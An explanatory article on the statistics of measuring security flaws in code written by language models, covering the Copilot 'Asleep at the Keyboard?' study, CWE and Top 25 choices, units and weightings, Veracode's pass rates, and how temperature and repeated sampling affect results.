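# Statistical pitfalls in measuring the security of code written by language models

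## How a study arrives at a percentage of vulnerable code

Programmers use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to finish a line of code, draft a function or build a whole application. By early 2026 AI was generating about half of the new code at Google, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). Some AI-written code, like some human-written code, contains security flaws, which are mistakes that could let an attacker read private data, alter it or take over a machine. Since 2021 academic groups and security companies have tried to measure how often the models make these mistakes, and have usually reported a percentage of vulnerable programs or a ranking of models.

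To measure the percentage of vulnerable code, researchers choose which flaws to look for, write programming tasks in which those flaws could occur, and have a model generate programs. They then discard some of the programs, run a detector over the rest, count what it detects, and compare the count with another number. A different decision at any of these steps can change the percentage.

The best-known example is a test of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that GitHub released as a preview in June 2021. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) gave Copilot 89 tasks, collected 1,689 programs and found about 40% of them vulnerable. They also published their tasks and the count for each one, so a reader can trace how they reached that percentage.

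### From a list of weaknesses to a count

Security researchers identify types of flaw by their number in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. MITRE's *New to CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that "under certain circumstances, could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities". CWE-798 is the use of hard-coded credentials, such as a password written directly in the source code. CWE-89 is SQL injection, in which text that an attacker enters on a website runs as a database command.

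Pearce and colleagues started from MITRE's 2021 list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses and left out seven. Most of the seven were architectural flaws or flaws that nobody can confirm from a single source file. The researchers prepared three tasks for each of the remaining 18, for a total of 54. Each task is a short unfinished program, typically a few lines of code and a comment describing what should come next. In one, the missing code is the part of a web application that removes a user's email address from a database. The researchers took some tasks from MITRE's examples and some from their detector's documentation, and invented the rest. No task initially contained the weakness being tested, but they designed each one so that a naive solution could introduce it.

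They then asked Copilot for up to 25 suggestions per task, at its default settings, and joined each suggestion to the unfinished program. That could have produced 1,350 programs. It produced 1,084 that the authors call valid, because Copilot did not always offer 25 different suggestions and because the authors threw out those with serious syntax errors. (A script first repaired trivial faults such as a missing brace.)

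The choice of which programs to discard sets the denominator of the percentage. Ji, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code*, gave 67 C tasks to five models and ran the results through a checker that tries to prove code free of certain errors. About 48% of the programs failed the check and 30% passed. The rest received no verdict, mostly because they did not compile or the checker ran out of time. Ji and colleagues kept those programs in the denominator and reported 48% as insecure. If they had counted only programs with a verdict, the figure would have been about 62%.

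The next step needs a detector, a method for deciding whether a program is vulnerable. For 40 of the 54 tasks, Pearce and colleagues used CodeQL, a static analyzer, which looks for flaws in source code without running it, for example by tracing whether a user's input can reach a database command unfiltered. They judged the programs for the other 14 tasks by hand because the answer depended on context that CodeQL could not supply, such as whether an uploaded file's size or type makes it "dangerous". Three of their rules affect how to interpret the result.

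The study checked each program only for the weakness that its task targeted. In a task targeting SQL injection, for example, a login function might be open to injection and also store passwords carelessly, but only the injection flaw would count. The resulting percentage is therefore lower than the share of programs with any flaw.

*Asleep at the Keyboard?*, a study of GitHub Copilot, did not check whether the generated programs worked. If a task called for deleting a record and Copilot wrote code that updated one, the error did not affect whether the code was counted as vulnerable. A program can therefore count as secure even if it fails to do its task, and it is hard to tell in advance whether this raises or lowers the percentage of vulnerable code.

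"Asleep at the Keyboard?" counted doubtful cases as safe. Copilot sometimes assembled a database command in a dangerous way but stopped before executing it. The paper marked this code as safe because it was not yet vulnerable, though the finished code most likely would have been. Similarly, where a program called a function that did not exist, the paper assumed the missing function would be sound. It also spot-checked CodeQL's verdicts but acknowledged that CodeQL might have flagged some harmless programs.

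Under these rules, 477 of the 1,084 programs (44.0%) were vulnerable. The share with the target weakness varied widely by task, from none of 18 programs in a task about redirecting web requests to all 24 in a task about memory allocation in C. (The abridged version of *Asleep at the Keyboard?* in the magazine Communications of the ACM states that every task produced vulnerable code at least once, but its own table contradicts this.) The vulnerable share was 50.3% for C and 38.4% for Python, but these figures are a poor comparison of the two languages because the C tasks focused more on memory errors, which rarely occur in Python.

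Two smaller experiments accompanied the main one. The first used 16 variations of a single SQL injection task, each changing a comment, the indentation, the named author or the surrounding code. The original task gave 6 vulnerable programs out of 25. With a securely written database function above the gap, 0 of 18 programs were vulnerable, compared with 17 of 18 when the function was insecure. The second experiment used 18 tasks in Verilog, a hardware design language, covering six hardware weaknesses, and all the results were marked by hand.

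| Experiment | Tasks | Valid programs | Vulnerable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 software weaknesses, C and Python | 54 | 1,084 | 477 | 44.0% |
| One SQL injection task and its variations, Python | 17 | 407 | 152 | 37.3% |
| Six hardware weaknesses, Verilog | 18 | 198 | 56 | 28.3% |
| All | 89 | 1,689 | 685 | 40.6% |

### What the 40% was meant to show, and how others quote it

The famous figure comes from the bottom row, which the paper prints as 40.73%, although its own counts give 40.6%. This is the least informative row in the table. Almost a quarter of its programs were written for slightly different versions of one SQL injection task, so the total depends on how many variations of that task were included. The 44.0% from the main experiment has a clearer meaning.

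Pearce and colleagues said they aimed to gauge how much scrutiny a developer should give to Copilot's suggestions. They studied its behaviour where a given vulnerability was possible, and acknowledged that their tasks were artificial and that real code is messier and has more context. They did not consider whether an attacker could exploit the flaws. In fairness to later readers, the article is inconsistent about its aim. The researchers open by asking how prevalent insecure generated code is, and say that one goal of the main experiment is to learn how often users might encounter insecure suggestions. Answering that would require tasks that resemble what users ask for.

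The restriction to risky tasks was the first detail that accounts of the study left out. One news item from the researchers' university, NYU Tandon's *AI can write code like humans*, kept it, giving the 40% "for certain tasks where security is crucial". Another, NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *CCS researchers find Github CoPilot generates vulnerable code 40% of the time* (2021), dropped it from the headline. *Technical Perspective*, the commentary that Communications of the ACM printed beside the abridged article, called the 89 tasks "typical programming tasks", although it ended with the caveat that they were synthetic and that the rate in practice might differ.

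Other papers have misstated what the study measured. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) reports that 40% of the programs contain "exploitable vulnerabilities", but nobody had tested whether the vulnerabilities could be exploited. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports 89 tasks across 18 weaknesses, which combines the total number of tasks with the number of weaknesses in the main experiment. Ji and colleagues tie all 1,689 programs to MITRE's Top 25, though 198 of them were hardware designs checked for weaknesses outside that list. These errors are small. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) describes the study more cautiously, saying that the tasks were built around high-risk weaknesses and that a large share of the completions were vulnerable.

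Reports of newer figures also generalize from the tasks tested to all AI-generated code. In 2025 Veracode, a company that sells code-security tools, tested more than 100 models on 80 coding tasks and found flaws in 45% of the results. TechRadar ran the headline *Nearly half of all code generated by AI*, and the OECD's incident monitor stated in *AI-Generated Code Found to Contain Security Flaws in Nearly Half of Cases* (2025) that 45% of AI-generated code contains known vulnerabilities.

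### Estimands, standard errors and p-values

Such retellings leave out the estimand, the statistical term for the exact quantity a study is meant to estimate. *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024), a guide for medical researchers, distinguishes the estimand from the estimator, which is the method of calculation, and from the estimate, which is the resulting number.

In the main Copilot experiment by Pearce and colleagues, the estimate is 44.0%, and the estimator is the number of vulnerable suggestions divided by the number of valid ones. The estimand is the share of valid suggestions that definitely contain the targeted weakness. It covers Copilot's 2021 preview, at default settings, on 54 tasks designed to make that weakness possible, and weights each task by the number of valid programs it yielded. Changing any part of this definition may change the number. Weighting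 every task equally gives an average of 45.8%. Counting only Copilot's top suggestion, which is closer to what a hurried programmer would accept, gives 44.4% (24 of 54 tasks). These three figures are close, but they might differ more in another study.

An estimand also has to specify whether the study is measuring performance only on its own tasks or on a larger set that those tasks sample. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to tests of AI systems. NIST, the US standards institute that employs them, defines the two measures in its *New Report*. "Benchmark accuracy" is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and "generalized accuracy" is its performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different sample of questions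 would have given a different score. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the fixed set even when the evidence that they differ in general is weak.

Suppose researchers draw 100 tasks at random from a very large collection, a model writes one program for each, and a perfect detector finds 40 of the programs vulnerable. The estimate is 40%, but another draw of 100 tasks might have given 37% or 44%. The standard error is the typical size of this variation from draw to draw. For a share *p* among *n* independent samples, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.4 × 0.6/100) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points.

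A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, in this case from 30.4% to 49.6%. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that if researchers repeated the study many times under valid assumptions, 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. This does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it.

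A second model writes programs for another 100 tasks from the same collection, and 50 are vulnerable. The difference between the models is 10 points, with a standard error of about 7 points (the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors). The 95% interval for the difference therefore runs from roughly −4 to 24 points. The p-value is about 0.15. If the two models had the same true rate, and every other assumption behind the calculation held, a gap of at least 10 points in either direction would occur about 15% of the time.

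A p-value of 0.15 does not mean that there is a 15% chance that the models are equally secure. A p-value above 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, does not show that they are equal either, because the confidence interval here still includes a gap of more than 20 percentage points. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found that such misreadings are common even among people with advanced statistical training.

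All these quantities measure only chance error, and only when their assumptions hold. The standard error can be small even when a detector misses half the flaws or the tasks don't match the code people actually write. It can also underestimate the chance error. For the 1,084 Copilot programs, the formula gives 1.5 percentage points, which is too small because about 20 programs came from each task and programs from the same task resemble each other. Pearce and colleagues warned that they might have too few samples per task for statistical conclusions.

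### Four kinds of claim

Researchers use these percentages to support four kinds of claim, and evidence that is good enough for one may be useless for another.

The most ambitious claim is an absolute rate, such as "40% of Copilot's code is vulnerable". To support it, the tasks must represent the code the claim describes, and the researchers must know how often their detector errs in each direction, since every error changes the percentage. Studies built on risky tasks fail the first condition by design. Ji and colleagues, whose tasks were also meant to provoke flaws, therefore call their result a "rough upper bound" on what models produce with little intervention. Even that description is too strong, because their checker covers only certain kinds of error. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that Schreiber and Tippe analysed 7,703 files in public GitHub repositories that were attributed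 to AI tools, and found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of them. This does not contradict the 40%, because the two studies estimate different quantities. The 40% is a rate among completions at known danger points, while the 12.1% is a rate among whole files that somebody chose to publish, possibly after correcting them.

A ranking of models can be informative even if the tasks don't represent all programming, as long as every model faces the same tasks and the claim is limited to tasks of that kind. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), for example, ranks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first, with 68% of its programs passing the security test, while more than half of the models had pass rates of 50–53%. Such a comparison also requires a detector that works equally well on each model's code, and an estimate of the uncertainty in the difference between two models, which a list of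 percentages alone doesn't provide.

Studies that compare conditions keep the model fixed and change something around it, usually the instructions. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, wrote specifications for 100 web applications and had two coding tools build each one twice, once from the specification alone and once with a paragraph of security requirements added. The paragraph cut the number of reported findings per application by about a third (a ratio of 0.65, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 0.71). Andročec considers the absolute number of findings uninterpretable because the scanners are too unreliable, but argues that the same scanners examined both versions and so biased both alike. This argument suits a comparison, but it assumes that the added paragraph did not change how well the scanners work on the code. That assumption needs checking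 here, because the paragraph also roughly doubled the number of outside software packages that the applications declared, and some of the scanners look up declared packages in lists of known flaws.

Finally, a claim about a trend compares different years, and more can change between years than between two prompts. Veracode reports that the average pass rate has barely moved, from 55% in its first report to 56% in 2026. This comparison measures progress in AI only if both reports used the same tasks, the same detector with the same rules, and a consistent way of choosing models. Veracode's summary gives 56% as the average across models, but it also gives 52% for general-purpose models and 51% for models specialised in coding, and no weighted average of 51 and 52 can equal 56. The figures must come from different sets of models or different ways of averaging, and either could produce a change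 of one point without any model having improved.

The standard of security also changes over time. Pearce and colleagues give the example of storing passwords. Programmers once considered it safe to scramble them with a method called MD5, and later with a single round of a stronger method, SHA-256, but by 2021 neither was good enough. A model that kept writing the same code would have been rated less secure as the standard rose.

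## Which weaknesses are counted, and in what units

The CWE list contained 956 weaknesses when version 5.0 came out in October 2026, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). No study tests them all. The main Copilot experiment covered 18, and the most widely quoted industry test covers four. The selection matters because a model can produce vulnerable code often for one weakness and rarely for another. In the Copilot experiment, 58 of 66 programs (88%) were vulnerable on tasks about null pointers, where C code uses a memory address without checking that it is valid. On tasks about cross-site scripting (XSS), where a website puts a visitor's text into a page without making it harmless, 12 of 63 programs (19%) were vulnerable. A study could report either rate, or almost any rate between them, depending on which weaknesses it tested.

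### One flaw, several numbers

MITRE arranges the weaknesses in a tree with four levels. From most abstract to most specific, the levels are pillars, classes, bases and variants. CWE-20 (improper input validation) is a class under the pillar CWE-707 (improper neutralization), so every case of CWE-20 is also a case of CWE-707.

A single mistake can fit several entries. Pearce and colleagues give the example of a few lines of C from a shopping-list program. The program asks how many items the list should hold, reads a number from the user and reserves memory for that many items, without checking whether the number is reasonable. They assign the code to five weaknesses:

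| Entry | Level | What is wrong with the code |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-20 | Class | It does not check the user's input |
| CWE-1284 | Base | It does not check a quantity, in particular |
| CWE-789 | Variant | It may reserve far too much memory |
| CWE-400 | Class | The user controls how much of a resource it consumes |
| CWE-190 | Base | Entering −1 produces a huge number, because the variable cannot hold negative values |

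This is one vulnerable program with arguably two coding mistakes (no upper limit and the wrong type of number) and five CWE entries. A study that adds up CWE labels could count it five times.

The result can also depend on how a script matches labels. If a task targets CWE-20 and the detector labels the flaw CWE-1284, a script that accepts only the exact number records the program as secure, while one that also accepts more specific entries below CWE-20 records it as vulnerable. A study therefore has to state its matching rule as well as its list of weaknesses. MITRE (2025) recommends labelling real vulnerabilities at the base or variant level, since abstract entries give too little detail about the cause. CWE version 5.0 added a formal "Overlaps" relation for entries that partly overlap, which MITRE considers uncommon. It also added 16 weaknesses and retired three, so a study should record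 which version it used.

### What the Top 25 and the OWASP Top 10 are for

Researchers often choose which weaknesses to count from MITRE's yearly *CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*. The 2025 edition draws on 39,080 records in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue of individual flaws in particular products. MITRE presents the list as a guide for investment and policy.

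The ranking combines how often a weakness causes a recorded vulnerability with how severe those vulnerabilities are on average. MITRE (2023) rescales the count for each weakness to run from 0 to 1:

frequency = (count − smallest count) / (largest count − smallest count)

It rescales the average severity in the same way, using Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores, which run from 0 to 10. The result reflects flaws that people found and reported in released products. It does not estimate how often programmers, let alone language models, make each mistake.

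The list also depends on how MITRE uses the tree, so an entry can drop out even if the code being written stays the same. In earlier years MITRE merged many specific entries into a more general one before counting, but it stopped in 2025. CWE-269, improper privilege management, had 219 records under the new method. MITRE (2025) calculates that it would have had 633 with its children included, probably enough to keep it in the Top 25. Pearce and colleagues had tested CWE-119, a general entry for memory errors, because it ranked 17th in 2021. It also dropped out in 2025, and MITRE (2025) links such falls to the change of method.

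The order at the top of the Top 25 changes too. Out-of-bounds writes, which write data outside a memory buffer, ranked first in 2021. In 2025 they ranked fifth, while XSS ranked first and SQL injection second, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities* (2025). A team that tests "the current Top 25" every year is therefore running a slightly different test each time.

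The other popular list is the Top 10 of OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. Help Net Security's *AI can write your code* describes it as a list of the most serious risks to web applications. Its entries are broader than most CWE entries. "Injection", for example, includes both SQL injection and XSS. The list alerts web developers to common dangers but is of little use for C code, where many of the worst flaws are memory errors.

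A study that uses either list tests weaknesses the list prioritizes, but usually doesn't weight them by their rank or score. The Copilot study, for example, had no more tasks for the weakness ranked first than for the one ranked 22nd. A study that reports "an OWASP Top 10 vulnerability" in a program may also have covered only a few of the weaknesses in those ten groups.

### Choices that move the total

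A study can check each program only for the weakness that its task targets, as the Copilot study did, or for every weakness its tool can detect. Checking for every weakness can give a much higher rate. The standard set of Python checks in CodeQL, the analyzer that Pearce and colleagues used, covered 153 security properties at the time. If each check independently had a 1% chance of flagging a program, the chance of at least one flag would be 1 − 0.99^153, or about 79%. Real checks are not independent, and many could never apply to a given program, but the calculation shows why a rate for "any flaw" means little without the number of checks. Adding checks can raise the rate but not lower it. Program length also affects this rate more than a target-only rate, because longer programs give the tool more places to find a flaw.

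Overlapping entries give some flaws extra weight. Pearce and colleagues tested CWE-787 (out-of-bounds write), CWE-125 (out-of-bounds read) and CWE-119, the parent of both. As a result, nine of the 54 tasks were about staying inside a memory buffer, compared with three about SQL injection. If each of the 18 weaknesses gets equal weight, the average vulnerability rate is 43.8%. Merging the three memory entries into one raises it only to 44.6%, because Copilot's failure rates on those entries (35%, 37% and 40%) were not far from its average. If the list had instead contained three overlapping entries for null pointers and one for memory buffers, the average would have been 49.4%.

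Leaving out weaknesses can have a larger effect. The average over all 25 would have been 32% if Copilot had never made any of the seven Top 25 mistakes that the study omitted, and 60% if it had made them every time. Both extremes are unlikely, but the experiment provides no data to narrow the range. The omissions are also not random, because tests that depend on static analyzers tend to leave out weaknesses that the code alone may not reveal. One example is missing authorization, the failure to check whether a user may do something, which ranks fourth in the 2025 Top 25. Whether a program has this flaw depends on who is supposed to have access. The results of these tests therefore apply to the kinds of flaw that an analyzer can recognise.

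The mix of weaknesses also complicates comparisons between languages. In the Copilot study, 50% of C programs and 38% of Python programs were vulnerable, but only five of the 18 weaknesses had tasks in both languages. On those five, 87 of 147 C programs (59%) and 35 of 145 Python programs (24%) were vulnerable, a gap of 35 points instead of 12. On the other 13 weaknesses, the rates were close, at 47% for C and 43% for Python.

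The larger gap of 35 points may not be the true one, because it rests on seven C tasks and eight Python tasks that do not match. Under CWE-20, for example, the Python tasks involved checking a web address, while the C task involved calculating the value of a share sale. A study that compares languages needs to test the same weaknesses in each, using matching tasks.

### Programs, findings, lines and severity

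After choosing the weaknesses, researchers have to decide what to count. The simplest unit is the vulnerable program, which is any program with at least one flaw. Some researchers instead count findings, the individual problems that a detector reports, and divide by the number of programs or by thousands of lines of code. Some also multiply each finding by a severity score.

The choice of what to count, and in what units, can reverse a ranking. Suppose that models A and B each write 100 programs for the same tasks (these numbers are invented). Model A writes 12,000 lines in total, and 30 of its programs are vulnerable, with 90 findings (20 of high severity and 70 of low severity). Model B writes 5,000 lines, and 40 of its programs are vulnerable, with 60 findings (25 high and 35 low). Model A ranks as more secure by the number of vulnerable programs, but model B does by the total number of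 findings.

| Unit | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable programs | 30% | 40% | A |
| Findings per program | 0.90 | 0.60 | B |
| Findings per 1,000 lines | 7.5 | 12.0 | A |
| Severity points per program (high = 5, low = 1) | 1.70 | 1.60 | B |
| Severity points per program (high = 10, low = 1) | 2.70 | 2.85 | A |

All five rows are correct descriptions of the same code. They suit different purposes.

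The share of vulnerable programs estimates how likely the next generated program is to need a security fix. It counts a program with one flaw the same as a program with ten, so it is less sensitive to how a detector counts repeated mistakes. For instance, a tool may report six findings when a program makes the same mistake in six database queries.

The number of findings per program is a closer measure of the work needed to review and repair the code. It suits whole applications because almost any large application will have at least one finding, so the share of vulnerable ones would be close to 100%. Andročec used it for 100 web applications in an experiment with security instructions. But the count depends heavily on whether the researchers merge duplicates, and a few programs with very many findings can dominate the average.

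Dividing the number of flaws by lines of code adjusts for program size, which helps when comparing programs that do different jobs. It can mislead when two models write code for the same job. If one model uses 120 lines and another uses 50, and both programs have the same number of flaws, the longer one has fewer flaws per line but is no safer for its users. Blank lines, comments and boilerplate can also lower the number of flaws per line.

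Severity weights try to measure harm, which is what most readers care about. In the example, A and B swap places when a serious flaw counts as more than seven minor ones, and no experiment on the models can determine the right weight. CVSS scores don't provide it either, because a score of 10 does not mean twice the harm of a 5. The severity of a flaw also depends on where the code runs. An injection flaw in a public payment site is more serious than the same flaw in a script that one person uses on a laptop, and a short generated function doesn't show where it will be used.

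Weighting weaknesses by known attacks would reflect actual harm more closely, but there is little data. MITRE also ranks weaknesses using only vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. In the 2025 data, the weakness in eleventh place had four records, and beyond tenth place a single record could change the order, so MITRE published a Top 10 instead of a Top 25 (MITRE, 2025).

### Veracode's four weaknesses

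The longest-running public series of results, from Veracode, shows how much can depend on a few categories. The *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025) describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four weaknesses. The weaknesses are SQL injection, XSS, the use of a broken or risky cryptographic algorithm, and log injection, in which unfiltered text from a user ends up in a program's log and can falsify it. Each task is one function with a part missing and a comment describing what that part should do, such as fetching a user's row from a database. The model writes the missing part, and Veracode's own static analyzer checks the result for the target weakness.

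Veracode gives three reasons for choosing these weaknesses. They belong to important classes in the OWASP Top 10. A programmer can fulfil each request securely or insecurely, so the test can measure which kind of code a model writes. The company also says its analyzer detects these weaknesses accurately enough to make manual review unnecessary. Veracode left out path manipulation, which lets a user reach files that should be off limits, because the right check depends on which files the application is meant to open.

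The prompts contain no security instructions because, Veracode argues, programmers usually concentrate on what the code should do and don't always notice when security is at stake. Veracode also kept the surrounding code to a minimum, since a model tends to imitate it. These choices are sensible for a test of default behaviour, but they affect the four weaknesses differently. For SQL and cryptography, the secure method is always right, so a model needs no further information to choose it. For XSS and log injection, the model has to know which variables contain text from an untrusted user, and a single function often doesn't show that. Veracode acknowledges that its tasks give models no way to find out. A low pass rate on those two weaknesses therefore shows that models don't clean data as a precaution, but not how they would do if they could see the whole application.

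The pass rates therefore fall into two groups. In the table, the 2025 figures come from the full report, the spring figures from Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), and the July figures from Veracode's report of that month. The October figures come from *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026), a developer's analysis of Veracode's latest post.

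| Edition | SQL injection | Cryptography | XSS | Log injection | Plain average of the four | Veracode's headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 80.4% | 85.6% | 13.5% | 12.0% | 47.9% | 55% |
| Spring 2026 | 82% | 86% | 15% | 13% | 49.0% | 55% |
| July 2026 | 83% | 87% | 15% | 12% | 49.3% | 56% |
| October 2026 | 83.7% | 87.4% | 18% | 12.6% | 50.4% | 62% |

No weakness has a pass rate anywhere near 55%. The average describes a test in which half the tasks are easy for the models and half are hard, and the proportions were Veracode's decision. An application that mostly queries a database might deserve weights of 60% for SQL injection, 20% for cryptography and 10% for each of the others. For the part of a website that displays what users write, XSS might deserve 60%, log injection 20% and the others 10% each. The same pass rates then give very different results:

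| Weighting | July 2026 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 49.3% | 50.4% | +1.2 |
| Database application | 69.9% | 70.8% | +0.9 |
| Website displaying users' text | 28.4% | 30.4% | +2.0 |

The weights are invented, but no less defensible than equal ones. They move the result by more than 40 points, far more than the six-point gain that Veracode announced in October. No fixed weighting, including these three, can reproduce that gain, because an average with fixed weights cannot rise by more than its fastest-rising category, and the largest gain in any category was about three points, for XSS.

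### Where the headline comes from

Vonk noticed part of this problem but could not resolve it. In October, the four weaknesses average 50.4% and the four languages 52.9%, both well below 62%. Vonk suggests that Veracode may weight the categories differently or give them different numbers of tasks, and notes that Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October.

Unequal weights are an unlikely explanation because each weakness has 20 tasks. A model's overall score is therefore the plain average of its four category scores, as long as nearly all its programs compile. Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) gives a compile rate of 99.9%. The headline and the category figures must therefore describe different sets of models, unless Veracode has changed the tasks. Most likely the headline averages only the latest models, while the category figures also include older ones. Vonk found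 that the 18 scores in the October ranking average 62.1%, which matches the headline. The 20 models listed in Veracode's October 2025 update average 56.6%. However, Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) attributes July's 56% to more than 100 models tracked since the start, which counts against this explanation.

If the explanation is right, the newest models are better at the difficult weaknesses than the category figures suggest. In October Veracode (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol joint first, at 73%. Even a model that passed every SQL and cryptography task would need to pass 46% of the XSS and log injection tasks to reach that score. By the same calculation, the 18 models together must have passed at least 24% of the XSS and log injection tasks, but the published figures for those two weaknesses average 15%. This assumes that the October test still had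 20 tasks per weakness, and Vonk could not find the number of tasks in either the post or the press release. Veracode could settle this by publishing category scores for each model.

The rest of the autumn ranking was much lower, with the last models between 44% and 50%. The leaders' score raised the record by one point in a year, from the 72% that GPT-5 Mini scored in October 2025, on an 80-task test where one task is worth 1.25 points. Veracode said the new record broke "the previous high of 68%", but 68% was only the best score of July 2026, and the company's own summary of the July report mentions the fall from 72% to 68%.

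Veracode has an interest in the results because it sells static analysis, automated repair and tools that screen outside software packages. In its July press release, it recommends those products as the remedy for insecure AI code. In October, according to Vonk, it concluded that a mid-range model with a Veracode scanner is better than a top model whose code nobody checks. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, and the company also reports results that don't suit a simple sales message, such as the 72% for GPT-5 Mini. But it chose the weaknesses, wrote the tasks and built the detector, and readers cannot repeat the calculation from the published averages.

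### What a fixed weighting can settle

If a study publishes its weights before the results are known, nobody can choose them to favour a particular model. If it also keeps the same weights from one edition to the next, a change in the score cannot come from a change in the mix. Readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own if the study also publishes the count of each weakness for each model.

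Fixed weights are not evidence that the chosen weaknesses are the important ones, and the score still doesn't measure the hundreds that the test leaves out. A test with fixed weights can also become outdated. It may keep awarding points for avoiding mistakes that models no longer make, and keep penalising mistakes that programmers' frameworks now prevent. The researchers eventually have to change the list. For one edition, they can run the old and new versions on the same models, so that readers can see how much of the difference in scores comes from the test.

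A single set of weights also can't show that one model is more secure than another for every purpose. Suppose the top two models in a ranking both pass 72.5% of an 80-task test like Veracode's. The first passes all the SQL and cryptography tasks and 45% of the XSS and log injection tasks. The second passes 90% of the SQL and cryptography tasks and 55% of the others. With the database weights above, the first model leads 89% to 83%. With the website weights, the second leads 62% to 56%. To rank at least as high as its rival under every weighting, a model must do at least as well on every weakness in the test.

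## Variation between tasks, wordings and repeated samples

Two teams that use the same weaknesses, weights and detector could still report different percentages for the same model. They might write different tasks for a weakness, word the same task differently, or get different programs from the same prompt.

In the main Copilot experiment by Pearce and colleagues, results varied between tasks, wordings and repeated samples. Three tasks involved checking uploaded files. In one, which should accept only PDF files, 14 of 16 programs were vulnerable, compared with 2 of 23 in another, which should accept only small, safe images. Two other tasks asked for a page where users register with a password. When the file also imported bcrypt, a library for storing passwords safely, 5 of 21 programs were vulnerable, compared with 18 of 20 without the import. When the researchers requested 25 versions of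 a function that saves a message to a database, 12 were open to SQL injection.

### Temperature

A language model writes a program one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is why repeated samples vary. Before each pick, a setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities. At temperature *T*, a token with original probability *p* gets a new probability proportional to *p*^(1/*T*).

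Suppose that a single token decides whether a program stores passwords safely, and that at temperature 1 the model has a 60% chance of choosing the safe option and a 40% chance of choosing the unsafe one. These chances become 69% and 31% at temperature 0.5, and 88% and 12% at 0.2. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so every program is safe, but every program would be unsafe if the original probabilities had been 40% and 60%.

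Lowering the temperature changes the rate of vulnerable code as well as the variation between samples. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to statistics for language-model tests, advises against lowering it just to reduce variance. In one example, a model takes a true/false test, and its chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature 1, the variance of a single score is 1/4, made up of 1/12 from differences between questions and 1/6 from randomness in generation. Repeated sampling can average away the randomness in generation. At temperature 0, the model gets each question always right or always wrong, so the variance is still 1/4 but comes entirely from differences between questions, which repeated sampling can't reduce.

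Experiments differ on how much temperature affects security. *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025) reports that temperatures of 0.8 to 1.0 improved its security scores by 38.2 percentage points on average, with a larger gain for injection flaws than for hard-coded credentials. An effect that large would exceed most differences between models. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found a milder effect. Temperature changed the vulnerability rates but not their order, and poorly specified prompts led to more vulnerable code at every temperature tested.

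A study's definition of what it estimates should include the temperature, but researchers can't always report it. Copilot's default temperature was not public in 2021, and Pearce and colleagues kept it because they wanted to test the product as users encountered it. GPT-5 did not let users set a temperature, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025).

### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee the same program

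Output at temperature 0 can vary between runs, especially from models that run on a provider's servers, although Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe it as deterministic in *Beyond Pass@k*. Computers round the result of each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ from *a* + (*b* + *c*) in the last digit. Graphics processors split long sums among many units working in parallel, and the order of addition can change from run to run. This usually doesn't affect the output, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that token. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) mentions another possible cause, the mixture-of-experts design, in which a model routes each token through a few of its many sub-networks.

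This leftover variation rarely changes a security result. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, gave three open models 108 tasks each at temperature 0 and generated three programs per task. The test results differed between repeats in 2 of the 324 cases. In *Give LLMs a Security Course* (2025), the overall security rate varied by at most 0.38% between runs. The text of the code varies more than the results do. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 6 to 11 different versions of its code per experiment at temperature 0. All were correct, and they differed in details such as variable names and comments.

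### What repeated runs measure

Results vary more between runs at higher temperatures, but the variation is still modest over a whole set of tasks. Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Safety*, had three open models each write three C++ programs for each of 851 competitive-programming tasks at temperature 1.0, then ran the programs with tools that report memory and arithmetic errors. Each model's share of programs with errors differed by no more than 1.8 percentage points between the three rounds. Peng, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Cross-Cutting Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Code*, ran five open models five times on 148 tasks at temperature 0.7, with another language model as the judge. The standard deviation of each model's rate between runs was 1.4 to 2.9 percentage points.

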